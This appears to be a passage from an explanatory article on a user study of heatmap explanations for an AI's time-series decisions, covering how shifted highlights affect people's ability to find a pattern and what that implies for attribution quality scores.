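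Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. At 70% correctness, 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group performed close to chance. You therefore can't find out whether a heatmap is good enough by asking readers if it makes sense.

Baer and colleagues simulated the AI's decisions instead of using a trained network, and they made the heatmaps themselves, so the highlighted stretch was correct about both the data and the AI. Their results apply most directly to localization scores, and a gap in DS of 0.05, for example, can't be converted into a loss of overlap. They also moved the highlight as a single block, whereas real attributions often have scattered errors, which might confuse people more or less than a shifted block does.

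Still, the results suggest a useful size of error to test for. Moving the highlight by about nine of the pattern's 30 steps left people close to guessing. If shifting an attribution by a similar proportion hardly changes its score, that score isn't suitable for choosing heatmaps for people who need to find a pattern. Smaller errors can also matter to the auditor, because a false reason on a refusal notice is a fault even if the applicant never notices it.
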